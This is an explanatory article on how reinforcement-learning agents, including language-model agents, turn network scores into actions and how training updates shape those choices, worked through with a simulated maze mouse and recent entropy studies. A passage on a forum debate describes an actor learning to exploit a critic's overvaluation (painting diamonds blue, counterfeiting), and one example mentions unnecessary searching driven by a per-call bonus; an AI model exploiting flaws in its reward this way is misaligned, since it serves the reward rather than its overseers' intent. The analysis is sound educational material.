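# Action selection in reinforcement-learning agents and how training shapes it

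## How an agent turns scores into an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting on its environment and collecting rewards. Some agents play chess or steer robots. Others use a language model to search the web, edit files or run code. At each step, the agent takes one of several possible actions. Action selection is the computation that turns the numbers from a trained network into that action.

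People usually ask why an agent made a particular choice, such as turning right or running a search when it could have used a calculator. Answering requires explaining what computed the choice, how training produced that computation, and what would have changed the outcome. The explanation should start with the computation, because someone who has the selection rule wrong will look for the cause in a part of the system that had no influence on the action.

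### A mouse at a junction

A simulated mouse is in a maze with one piece of cheese. The state is the full situation at a given moment, which here means the walls and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. An action is a step in one of the open directions. After each action the environment returns a reward, which here is 1 for the step onto the cheese and 0 for any other step. At one junction the mouse can go left and reach the cheese on its third step, or go right, along a corridor through the top-right corner, and reach it on the ninth. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the mouse never turns back.

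The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later reward discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, going left has a return of 0.9² = 0.81 and going right has a return of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Both routes end at the same cheese, so the returns differ only because of discounting, and they would be equal with γ at 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives an example of milder discounting, in which γ is 0.99 and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. He also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, which is one in ten for the mouse when γ is 0.9.

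A policy is a function that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its possible actions. Suppose that at this junction the mouse's policy gives 0.574 to right and 0.426 to left. The value of the junction is the expected return from there, 0.426 × 0.81 + 0.574 × 0.43 ≈ 0.59. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state, written Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the expected return after action a in state s and V(s) is the value of that state. Left has an advantage of about +0.22 and right of about −0.16. These figures depend on the policy as well as on the maze. If the mouse always went left, the junction would have a value of 0.81 and going left would have an advantage of zero.

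Many training methods learn both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates return. Training uses the critic to evaluate the actor's actions, and an update called the policy gradient makes sampled actions more likely in proportion to their advantage. A common kind of critic estimates only V, so it outputs one number for the whole junction (0.59 if it is accurate) rather than separate values for left and right.

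An agent may see only part of its environment. Murphy gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each of which may need a different action. Such an agent keeps an internal state, which it updates from its observations and past actions, and its policy chooses actions based on that state. Two identical views can therefore lead to different actions, and an explanation based only on the current view will miss the reason.

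A language-model agent fits the same scheme, except that its state is text rather than the mouse's square. The model takes the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to parts of a run, describes two ways to divide a run into actions. In the first, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. In the second, the action is the model's complete response in one turn, after which the environment runs a tool or loads a page and sends back the result. The division matters because runs are long. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so a typical run would contain many thousands of actions under the first division and about 64 under the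 second.

### From scores to a choice

The simplest selection rule, ε-greedy, uses value estimates. A network estimates Q for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. With K actions, the top one has probability 1 − ε + ε/K. If ε is 0.05 and an agent is choosing between two exits, it takes the better-rated exit with probability 0.975 and the other with probability 0.025. The random draw ignores the network's output, and the size of the gap between the estimates has no effect, so estimates of 0.81 and 0.43 give the same probabilities as 0.81 and 0.80. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, raised the related objection that when the rule departs from the best-rated action, it is no more likely to try a promising alternative than a hopeless one.

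Agents often keep making random moves after training is over. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), reported its average scores on seven video games with ε still at 0.05, so about fifty of every thousand choices were random draws. HNeat, a rival method in the same comparison, produced deterministic policies that got the same score every time, whereas the DQN had to cope with whatever situations its random moves led to.

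Softmax spreads the probability more finely. It turns a score z(a) for each action into a probability by exponentiating and dividing by the sum:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T), with the sum running over all actions b.

T is the temperature. In the version that uses value estimates, a temperature near zero gives the greedy choice and a very high one gives every action the same probability (*MaxInfoRL*, 2024). Randomness enters after the formula, when the program uses a random number generator to draw one action from the probabilities the network computed.

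The scores can be estimated rewards or logits. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe a rule, Boltzmann exploration, that puts estimated rewards into the softmax formula. With the mouse's true returns of 0.81 for left and 0.43 for right, it would go left with probability 0.59 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.1. They add that the method works well when the best action's value is well above the others, and somewhat worse when the values are close. *MaxInfoRL* cites a 2017 result by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that the standard form is suboptimal even in the simplest settings, a key weakness being that it ignores how uncertain the estimates are. A policy network uses logits instead, which are not forecasts of reward. Estimates of return settle near the true returns, so the gaps between them stay bounded. Training can keep pushing logits further apart, so the softmax can give nearly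 all the probability to one action even at temperature 1.

A random policy can be the best choice even after training is finished, if the agent can't tell some situations apart. For example, an agent might have to leave a corridor of three squares that look identical to it, where the exit is at the right-hand end and the left and right moves are swapped in the middle square. An agent that chooses right 95 percent of the time needs about 44 steps on average to get out. The best available policy chooses right with probability 0.59 and needs fewer than 12.

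Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor voltage, can't be listed and scored one by one. Instead, the network usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the program draws the action from it. If the mouse is a robot whose network outputs a mean turn of 12 degrees to the right with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, about 27 percent of the draws will turn it left. In use, engineers often take the mean instead of drawing at random, which is harmless when the distribution is narrow but can make the robot fail badly when it is wide. For example, a normal distribution has only one peak, so a robot that has learned to use both arms of a T-junction, at 90 degrees to either side, can only do so with a mean near zero and a large standard deviation. If the program then takes the mean, the robot drives straight ahead into the wall.

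Chess and Go programs of the AlphaZero type put a search between the network and the move. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and its network has two outputs: a prior probability P(s,a) for each move and a value for the position. Before each move the program walks down a tree of possible continuations many times over. At each position it follows the move with the highest

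Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where Q is the average result found so far below that move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that have a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When a walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program passes the result back up the path, reversing the point of view at each level because the players alternate. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives the case of a move that wins a pawn, which the network may favor at first. If strong replies turn up below it, its average falls and the visits go elsewhere. Drawing more samples from the network's first probabilities would never have uncovered those replies.

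The move then depends on the visit counts at the root of the tree. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) writes the rule as

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ),

which is a softmax over the logarithms of the visit counts, with τ as its temperature. Give the mouse a search of this kind, with 800 walks, c = 1, its own policy as the prior, and evaluations that return the true 0.81 and 0.43. (There is no opponent, so nothing needs reversing.) The arithmetic gives about 760 visits to left and 40 to right. With τ at 1 the mouse goes left 95 times in 100, although the network alone would have sent it right more often than not.

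An agent that uses search can add randomness at several points. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), added random noise to the priors at the root during training. The noise setting was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, scaled inversely to the number of legal moves in a typical position. In training, the program ran 800 simulations per search and sampled moves in proportion to their visit counts. In evaluation, it always took the most visited move. The chess system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also varies its starting positions. About half of its games start after a short random opening, and the rest start from archived positions with interesting alternatives still to explore.

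AlphaZero changed its rule between training and evaluation because an agent that always takes the action it currently scores highest learns little about the alternatives. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the noise and sampled moves used in training take the program through a more diverse set of positions, which makes its value estimates more accurate. They also make it play worse, so it evaluates and improves a weakened version of itself, which slows learning. A deployed chess program doesn't need this variety. The DQN, however, kept its random moves during evaluation, so one cannot infer which rule an agent used for an action just from whether it was being trained or evaluated.

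### When the action is a string of tokens

A language model applies softmax to its logits to get a probability for each token, and the program running the model draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. An action in the ordinary sense takes many such draws. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a text adventure in which the agent writes "go south". The game carries out only complete commands, so "go" alone changes nothing. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, distinguishes free text, which doesn't change the outside world, from actions such as a search or a move north, which are usually enclosed in special markers. A program outside the model finds the markers and executes the action between them.

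The probability of a whole tool call is a product, which *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) writes as the probability of choosing the tool times the probability of each argument given the tool and the arguments before it. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a search tool and 0.4 to a calculator. A search can be worded in many sensible ways, and the most likely query has probability 0.3, so the most likely search call has probability 0.18. The calculation to run is nearly fixed, with probability 0.9, so the calculator call has probability 0.36. The calculator call is the most probable action, but a program that takes the top option at every stage will run the search. Lowering the temperature on each token is therefore not the same as choosing the most probable action.

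The actions "go left" and "go right" share their first word, so only the logits at the second word separate them. If the model reasons before acting, the choice may be largely determined earlier. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes the usual process, in which the model first samples a reasoning text from the goal and the observation, then samples an action given the goal, the observation and that text. If the text happens to end with "the cheese is on the left", the logits for the final word may overwhelmingly favor one side, and the random draw that determined the action may have happened fifty words earlier. The probability of going left given the observation alone is an average over all the reasoning texts the model might have written, weighted by the probability of each text.

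### The arithmetic of the junction

The mouse's probabilities of 0.574 and 0.426 come from logits, and the logits come from components, which are identifiable parts of the network's computation. A cheese-seeking component adds 1.2 to the logit of left. A corner-seeking component adds 1.5 to the logit of right. The rest of the network adds nothing to either. (The numbers are invented, although researchers have studied a real maze-solving network with a similar conflict.) With two actions, softmax reduces to a function of one difference:

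p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(right) − z(left))/T)).

The scores differ by 0.3, so right has probability 0.574 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the formula divides that difference by 0.1 to get 3, which raises the probability of right to 0.953.

| Case | Logit of left | Logit of right | Temperature | p(left) | p(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
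| Both components, low temperature | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| Corner component removed | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| Cheese component removed | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| 5 added to both logits | 6.2 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| Cheese component raised to 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.937 | 0.063 |

Only the differences between logits affect the action probabilities. A component that adds 5 to the logits of both exits has no influence on the turn, even if it is the most active component in the network. For the same reason, a logit of 1.5 for right is uninformative without the logit for left. The same holds with more than two actions. If the mouse can also stay put, with a logit of 0, the probability of right falls to 0.509 and that of left to 0.377, but right remains 1.35 times as likely as left because that ratio depends only on the difference of 0.3 between their logits.

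How much a component changes the choice depends on the other logits and the temperature. The corner component adds 1.5 to the logit for right in every case here, but removing it changes the probability of right by different amounts. In the original case, the probability falls by 0.343, from 0.574 to 0.231. With the cheese component already removed, it falls by 0.318, from 0.818 to 0.5. With the cheese component at 4.2, it falls by only 0.048, because right was already very unlikely. In the original case at temperature 0.1, it falls from 0.953 to almost zero. A claim such as "the corner component accounts for a third of the choice" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the other logits and the temperature.

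Contributions from separate components add up in logits but not in probabilities. Starting from an even 0.5, the corner component alone raises the probability of moving right by 0.318, and the cheese component alone lowers it by 0.269. These changes sum to a gain of 0.049, but the actual gain with both components present is 0.074. It is therefore safer to record contributions as differences in logits and convert to probabilities at the end.

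Even for logits, adding up the components' contributions works only if the components don't affect each other. The last layer of a typical policy network multiplies each activation by a weight and sums the products, so each activation there contributes an exact amount to each logit. But a component in an earlier layer also feeds other components. If the cheese component took part of its input from the corner component, deleting the corner component would also change the 1.2, and the resulting probability would no longer be 0.769. The junction example assumes that the two are independent, and in a real network, researchers have to test that by intervening.

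### Common mistakes

Whether value estimates affect an agent's choice of action depends on its design. A DQN chooses entirely by its value estimates. In AlphaZero, the value output helps decide the move by evaluating positions inside the search. An actor-critic agent that only samples from its policy doesn't use the critic to choose, so deleting the critic after training would leave every action probability unchanged. The mouse, for example, goes right more often even though an accurate estimate of the return is 0.81 for left and 0.43 for right, because its logits are the sum of the two components and include no estimate of return. It would be false to say that the mouse went right because it expected more reward there: the estimate is higher for left, and it played no part in the choice. A critic that estimates only V doesn't even rank the exits. The critic still belongs in an account of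 training, because it helped shape the policy. The policy and critic may also share early layers, in which case information the critic uses may influence the logits through those layers.

Another mistake is to infer a preference from a single random sample. An ε-greedy mouse that rates left higher will still go right about once in forty visits to the junction, because of the random draw and not because of anything about the corner or the cheese. With softmax, the components do set the odds, so they explain the probability of 0.574, but they don't explain why this run went right and another, from the same square with the same network, went left. Distinguishing 0.574 from an even chance by watching the mouse takes around 180 visits if the gap is to be twice the standard error, whereas the probability can be calculated from the logits on a single visit.

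Runs are harder to repeat with language models. Zhang points out that feeding the same text back into a model does not restore its exact state, which includes stored intermediate results and the state of the random sampler, and that even resuming that state would not restore the outside environment. He recommends first measuring how much nominally identical runs differ. If changing something then produces a smaller difference than that, the difference is not evidence about what caused the action.

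People also confuse the network with the agent. The network is a function from inputs to numbers, while the agent also includes a selection rule, a temperature, perhaps a search, a program that parses tool calls, and the connection to an environment. At temperature 1, an agent built on the mouse's network goes right 57 percent of the time. At temperature 0.1 it goes right 95 percent of the time, and with 800 walks of search it goes left 95 percent of the time. The weights are the same in all three cases, so "the network prefers the corner" can fairly describe the logits and still wrongly predict which way the agent turns.

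## What one training update does to the choice

The network computes the logits at the junction, 1.2 for left and 1.5 for right, using weights learned in training. A training program lets the agent act, scores the outcome and adjusts the weights slightly, so the network computes different logits next time.

### The policy gradient at the junction

Training tries to raise the expected return, which at the junction is p(left)·Q(left) + p(right)·Q(right). Call it J. Its slope with respect to a logit z(b) shows which way to move that logit:

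∂J/∂z(b) = Σ Q(a) · ∂p(a)/∂z(b) = Σ p(a) · Q(a) · ∂log p(a)/∂z(b), with both sums running over all actions a.

The second step works because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. The new sum weights each action by its own probability, so it is an average over the actions the agent would take. The program can therefore estimate it from one action and its return, without knowing what the other action would have earned. Subtracting a fixed number from every Q(a) leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so their derivatives sum to zero. Subtracting the value of the state turns Q(a) into the advantage.

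For a softmax at temperature 1, log p(a) is z(a) minus the logarithm of Σ exp(z(c)). Its derivative with respect to z(b) is 1 if b is the chosen action and 0 otherwise, minus p(b). With step size η and advantage A, the update is

Δz(b) = η · A · (1[b chosen] − p(b)).

Early in training, a critic's estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose it estimates the junction's value as 0.21 when the true value is 0.59. The mouse goes left and gets a return of 0.81, so the estimated advantage of going left is 0.81 − 0.21 = 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the left logit changes by 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.426) = +0.172 and the right logit by 0.5 × 0.6 × (0 − 0.574) = −0.172. The logits are now 1.372 for left and 1.328 for right, so the probability of left has risen from 0.426 to 0.511 and right has become less likely, even though the mouse didn't try it on this run.

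If the mouse had gone right, it would have earned 0.43. That also beats 0.21, so the update would have raised the probability of right from 0.574 to 0.597. A single update can strengthen the worse action. Averaged over both turns, each weighted by its probability, the left logit rises by

η · p(left) · p(right) · (Q(left) − Q(right)),

which is about 0.046 per visit. The critic's estimate doesn't appear in this expression. A bad estimate makes individual updates noisier, but the average still favors the better exit.

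### Credit for a bystander

An update changes a network's weights rather than adjusting each logit directly, as we have assumed so far. Each last-layer weight changes by the logit's change from the formula times the activation of the component that the weight connects to the logit. Suppose the cheese and corner components each have an activation of 1 at the junction, so their weights are 1.2 and 1.5. Suppose also that a third component responds to a lamp on the wall, which has nothing to do with where the cheese is. The lamp happens to be lit, so this component also has an activation of 1, but its weight to the left logit is zero.

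| Component | Feeds | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | left | 1.2 | 1.372 |
| Corner | right | 1.5 | 1.328 |
| Lamp | left | 0 | 0.172 |

The lamp component gains as much as the cheese component. The left logit is now 1.372 + 0.172 = 1.544, and the mouse will go left with probability 0.554 when the lamp is lit and 0.511 when it is off. The lamp now affects the mouse's choice, although it never affected the reward. If deleting the lamp component lowers the probability of going left, this shows that the policy uses the lamp, but not that following the lamp ever helped the mouse.

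Older learning systems had a related problem. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how feedback becomes improvement, describes the rule-based systems that John Holland began to study in the 1970s. In these systems, rules that produced good outputs passed part of their credit back to the rules that had activated them. Parasitic rules could accumulate credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing. According to the essay, backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight affects a network's output, corrects this flaw. But here it computes each weight's effect on the probability of the action taken. A larger lamp weight would have made the left turn more likely, and the left turn went well, so the update increases the lamp weight.

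Varied episodes can undo the mistake. Suppose the cheese is sometimes on the right, and the lamp is lit just as often in those mazes as in the others. When the cheese is on the right, turning left is worse, so Q(left) − Q(right) is negative and the average update lowers the lamp weight. Over many mazes, the increases and decreases roughly cancel. But updates keep raising the weight of a component that is active only when the cheese is on the left.

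More episodes in the same maze don't help, because the lamp weight gets the same average increase of 0.046 on every visit when the lamp is lit. A better critic doesn't help either. With accurate advantages of +0.22 for left and −0.16 for right, a left turn adds 0.063 to the lamp weight, and a right turn adds 0.034, because making right less likely means raising the left logit. No amount of reward can distinguish two components that are always active together. Once the mouse goes left almost every time, p(left) · p(right) is close to zero, so the updates nearly stop and the lamp weight stays where it is.

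The essay makes a similar point about whole actions. A policy gradient can credit a reward to every action the agent took beforehand, useful or not, and these errors average out only if the agent encounters the same situations repeatedly. For errors in crediting components to average out, the situations must also recur in different combinations, with the lamp lit and unlit and the cheese on either side. If a language model solves a math problem after a pointless digression, training also credits the digression and any internal actions along the way.

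### Other ways to update a choice

Q-learning, the method behind the DQN, adjusts value estimates and has no separate policy. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action taken toward the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Suppose the estimates are 0.50 for left and 0.60 for right, the target for left is 0.81, and each update moves the estimate for left a tenth of the way to its target. If the estimate for right stays at 0.60, four updates bring left to 0.53, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.61. With ε at 0.05, the first three updates leave the action probabilities unchanged. The fourth raises the probability of left from 0.025 to 0.975, whereas a policy-gradient agent would have shifted its probabilities a little with each update.

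Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a critic, but the actor receives only the advantage, one number for each action taken. PPO reuses each batch of runs for several updates, and it stops pushing an action's probability further once it has moved too far, usually 20 percent, from its value when the program recorded the run. At the junction, the single update above already multiplied the probability of left by 1.20, so PPO would raise it almost no further based on that turn.

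Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced for language models, has no critic. The program runs the same prompt several times and calculates each result's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the mouse makes four runs from the junction, one to the left with a return of 0.81 and three to the right with a return of 0.43 each. The average is 0.525 and the standard deviation about 0.165, so left gets an advantage of +1.73 and right −0.58. If right had returned 0.80, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If two of eight answers to a math problem are correct, those two also get +1.73 and the other six −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight are correct or all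 are wrong, their rewards are the same and the group provides nothing to learn from.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are mostly used for continuous actions such as steering angles, and their critics take the action as an input. The training program can therefore calculate how the estimated return would change if the action were slightly different, and it uses that slope to update the actor's weights. If the robot mouse turns 12 degrees to the right and the critic's estimate rises by 0.01 for each further degree, the update makes the actor turn more sharply, even if the robot has never tried a sharper turn. PPO and GRPO, by contrast, can only make recorded actions more or less likely. SAC also adds a bonus for keeping the actions random.

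### Whether an actor absorbs its critic's errors

An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, shows why the distinction matters. One participant argued that the critic trains the actor, but the actor doesn't run the critic when it chooses. In this view, if an agent earned money for doing tasks in training and never counterfeited any, the critic gave no feedback on counterfeiting. The actor therefore never learned a tendency to counterfeit, however highly the critic might have rated the result. The other participant replied that the gradients from the critic give the actor a lot of information, including about the critic's weaknesses. If a critic overvalues blue diamonds, the actor gets steeper gradients toward actions that obtain them, and in a new place with blue paint it might paint its diamonds blue.

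They had different algorithms in mind. The reply describes DDPG and SAC, where the critic's slope moves the actor toward nearby actions the critic overrates, whether or not the agent has tried them. The first argument fits PPO better, although the participant who made it said the source of the gradients made almost no difference. The source does matter for untried actions in familiar states, but it matters much less for states the agent never reached, because DDPG and SAC also compute the critic's slope only at states in their training data. The counterfeiting argument therefore holds for both kinds of algorithm if it is limited to what the actor learned during training.

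A critic that passes only a number can also distort what the actor learns. Suppose it overrates squares with a blue tile by 0.3, and the program computes the advantage of a step as the reward plus 0.9 times the critic's value for the next square, minus its value for the current one. The computed advantage of stepping onto a blue tile is then 0.27 too high, and the actor will learn to step on blue tiles until enough real returns have corrected the critic. If the program instead uses the full return to the end of the run, the critic's value is only subtracted from that return, and its error averages out as it did at the junction. Many PPO systems blend the two calculations. Judging how far an actor has absorbed a critic's errors therefore requires knowing how the program computed the advantage as well as which algorithm it used.

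Whether an actor that learned to collect blue diamonds will use a bucket of paint to turn other diamonds blue depends on how its learned components behave in a situation that never came up in training. We can't predict that from the update rule alone.

### What repeated updates do to the spread of choices

Entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is zero when one action is certain, and with two actions it reaches its maximum of 0.693 when both are equally likely. The entropy of the mouse's policy started at 0.682, and the update after the left turn raised it to 0.693 by making the less likely exit more probable. If the mouse had gone right with the same advantage of 0.6, entropy would have fallen to 0.656.

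If the mouse follows the average update with accurate returns, it needs about 70 visits before it goes left 95 percent of the time and about 290 to reach 99 percent. Nothing in the rule keeps the right-hand exit in use. If someone moved the cheese to the right once the mouse was going left 99 percent of the time, the mouse would take about a hundred visits on average to try the right-hand exit.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this narrowing in language models. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems that a program could check. Each round used 512 prompts, with eight sampled answers per prompt. Training included no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted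 for 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance. By step 800, the figures were 94 and 93 percent.

Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H with R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and the data. Setting H to zero gives a performance ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in math and 1.2 in coding. The fit is useful for forecasting, but it can't show that losing entropy caused the gains, or that running out of it caused the plateau, because entropy fell as performance rose within each run. Cui and colleagues note that patterns differed in studies that used other models or data from other policies, and they don't claim the relation is universal.

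For a small step, the update rule changes entropy by roughly minus the covariance, across actions, between log p(a) and Δz(a), the change in the action's logit. If the logits of already likely actions rise, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If an unlikely action does well, entropy rises. For the left turn at the junction, the formula predicts a rise of 0.025, but the actual rise was 0.011 because the step was large enough to move the mouse's choice probabilities past an even split, where entropy peaks. In language-model training, the covariance stayed mostly positive because tokens that were already likely tended to be rewarded.

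Cui and colleagues then limited the updates to tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov drops the gradient for a small random selection of tokens with positive covariance. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the largest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a results page published with the verl training library, gives both methods' averages over seven math benchmarks. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, plain GRPO scored 45.8, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. On the 7-billion model, the scores were 38.6, 40.4 and 40.6. *Recipe* claims improvements on every benchmark, but its own scores for Clip-Cov are slightly below GRPO's on the AMC competition problems at both model sizes.

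PPO's limits on each update also affect the spread of probabilities. With a 20 percent limit, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 per batch, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, therefore raises the upper limit to 28 percent, a change called Clip-Higher. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of the limits by using random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are good. Under the paper's stated conditions, the limits still make the policy more or less certain. The upper limit on positive advantages lowers entropy, and the lower limit on negative ones raises it.

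Clip-Higher doesn't always prevent the narrowing. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) trained models to drop redundant reasoning on problems they had already solved. Entropy fell quickly despite Clip-Higher, as the probabilities of words that had opened up alternative lines of reasoning moved close to one or zero. The researchers added KL-Cov to slow the fall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, favors Clip-Cov but reports that one run with it had an early gain followed by a collapse in answer lengths. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated.

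A later experiment supports the covariance account. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six training objectives and 8,000 problems. Excluding failed runs, covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighboring checkpoints 95.5 percent of the time. At the junction, the formula also predicted the correct direction, but the rise it predicted was more than twice the actual rise.

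The same experiment is evidence against using entropy to measure how well training is going. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its models still solved 61 and 71 percent of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set. Another, Clip-Cov, had the best average accuracy on the smaller model, but on the larger one its MATH500 score fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps. These results don't refute Cui and colleagues' curve, because it describes runs without entropy control and several of the six objectives control entropy on purpose. Each run used a single random seed, so the ranking of the methods might change with other seeds.

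Yu and colleagues suggest that entropy ranks the runs poorly because it averages different kinds of uncertainty together. Failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models, and in 10 of them the difference remained in a stricter comparison on shared questions. Training that removes only failed attempts lowers entropy and does no harm. But training can also remove alternative correct methods, and they found at least some such loss in every trained model they could assess. A drop in entropy therefore doesn't show whether the agent stopped making a mistake or lost a good alternative.

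### The few tokens where the choice is open

Averages also don't show where in an answer the model is uncertain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning on problems from AIME, an American math competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had more than 0.672, close to the mouse's 0.682. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which set the direction of the reasoning that follows. The most certain ones mostly finished a word, a piece of code or a formula.

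They then trained models with DAPO, once with updates from every token and once with updates only from the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% |
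|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other 80 percent of tokens made it much worse. The update rule explains part of this. When the program draws a token that had probability 0.99, the token's logit moves by 0.01 times η·A. The logit of a token drawn at probability 0.5 moves fifty times as far. Most low-entropy tokens therefore contribute little to an ordinary update, and dropping them should have little effect.

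It doesn't explain why dropping them helped the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it preserved exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher with the top 20 percent than with all tokens. The models also wrote longer answers, averaging about 7,200 tokens compared with 5,800 at 32 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B first needed training on answers written by a Qwen model, and although the restricted method still scored higher, both scores were so low that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

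In Wang and colleagues' runs, training changed little about which positions were most uncertain. After 1,360 steps on Qwen3-14B, about 87 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as in the base model, and the tokens that started out most uncertain tended to become even more uncertain. In Cui and colleagues' runs, by contrast, entropy fell almost to zero. The set-ups differed in at least one relevant way, since Wang and colleagues used Clip-Higher, while Cui and colleagues' main runs kept the ordinary 20 percent limit.

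An agent that reasons before it acts may make its choice well before it names the action. The word that names the action may already have a probability near 1 when the model writes it, in which case an update barely changes its logit. If the model could easily have written something other than "however" forty tokens earlier, most of the learning from that run happened at that word.

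## Tracing a choice back through the agent's training

The update rule explains how rewarded actions become more likely, but not why this mouse has a component that favors the top-right corner. The mouse was never rewarded for visiting corners, but it developed this component because of what happened during its own training.

Tracing a choice back means finding out what the agent could already do when reward training began, what it tried, which attempts earned reward, and what else was usually present when those attempts succeeded. Suppose the mouse started with random weights and so had no useful habits. It wandered through thousands of mazes and earned a reward of 1 whenever it reached the cheese, which was always in the top-right corner. The updates strengthened components that responded to the cheese and components that responded to the corner, and the rewards provided no way to tell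 the two apart. At our junction the cheese is somewhere else, so for the first time the two groups of components push the mouse toward different exits.

The same questions apply to a language-model agent that runs a web search before it answers. If the model searched just as often before reward training, the reward didn't introduce the habit. If the reward code added a bonus for every tool call, the agent may search unnecessarily. If training rewarded only correct answers, but nearly all the questions that required a search contained a date, the agent may have learned to search whenever a question contains one. Checking these possibilities requires the starting model, the recorded runs, the reward code and the training tasks. Someone with just the finished agent can only guess at its training history.

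### Actions the agent never tried

Suppose the mouse has a third option at the junction, a narrow gap in the wall, with a logit of −5. It will go through the gap about once in 1,200 visits, so it has only an 8 percent chance of trying it in the first hundred. If the mouse goes left and does 0.6 better than expected, with a step size of 0.5 as before, the logit of the gap falls by 0.00026. If going left turns out 0.6 worse than expected, the logit of the gap rises by the same amount. These changes are the same whether the gap leads to cheese or to a trap. The logit of an untried action can rise when other actions turn out worse than expected, but what the untried action would lead to has no effect until the agent takes it.

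Any larger gain has to come from generalization. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update from one maze changes the logits in all the others. If the mouse has squeezed through gaps elsewhere and found cheese, the resulting updates may also raise the logit for squeezing through this gap. DDPG and SAC rely on generalization too, because their critics estimate the value of untried actions from ones the agent did try. An explanation that attributes an entirely new action to reward should therefore identify the rewarded behavior it generalized from and what the two situations have in common.

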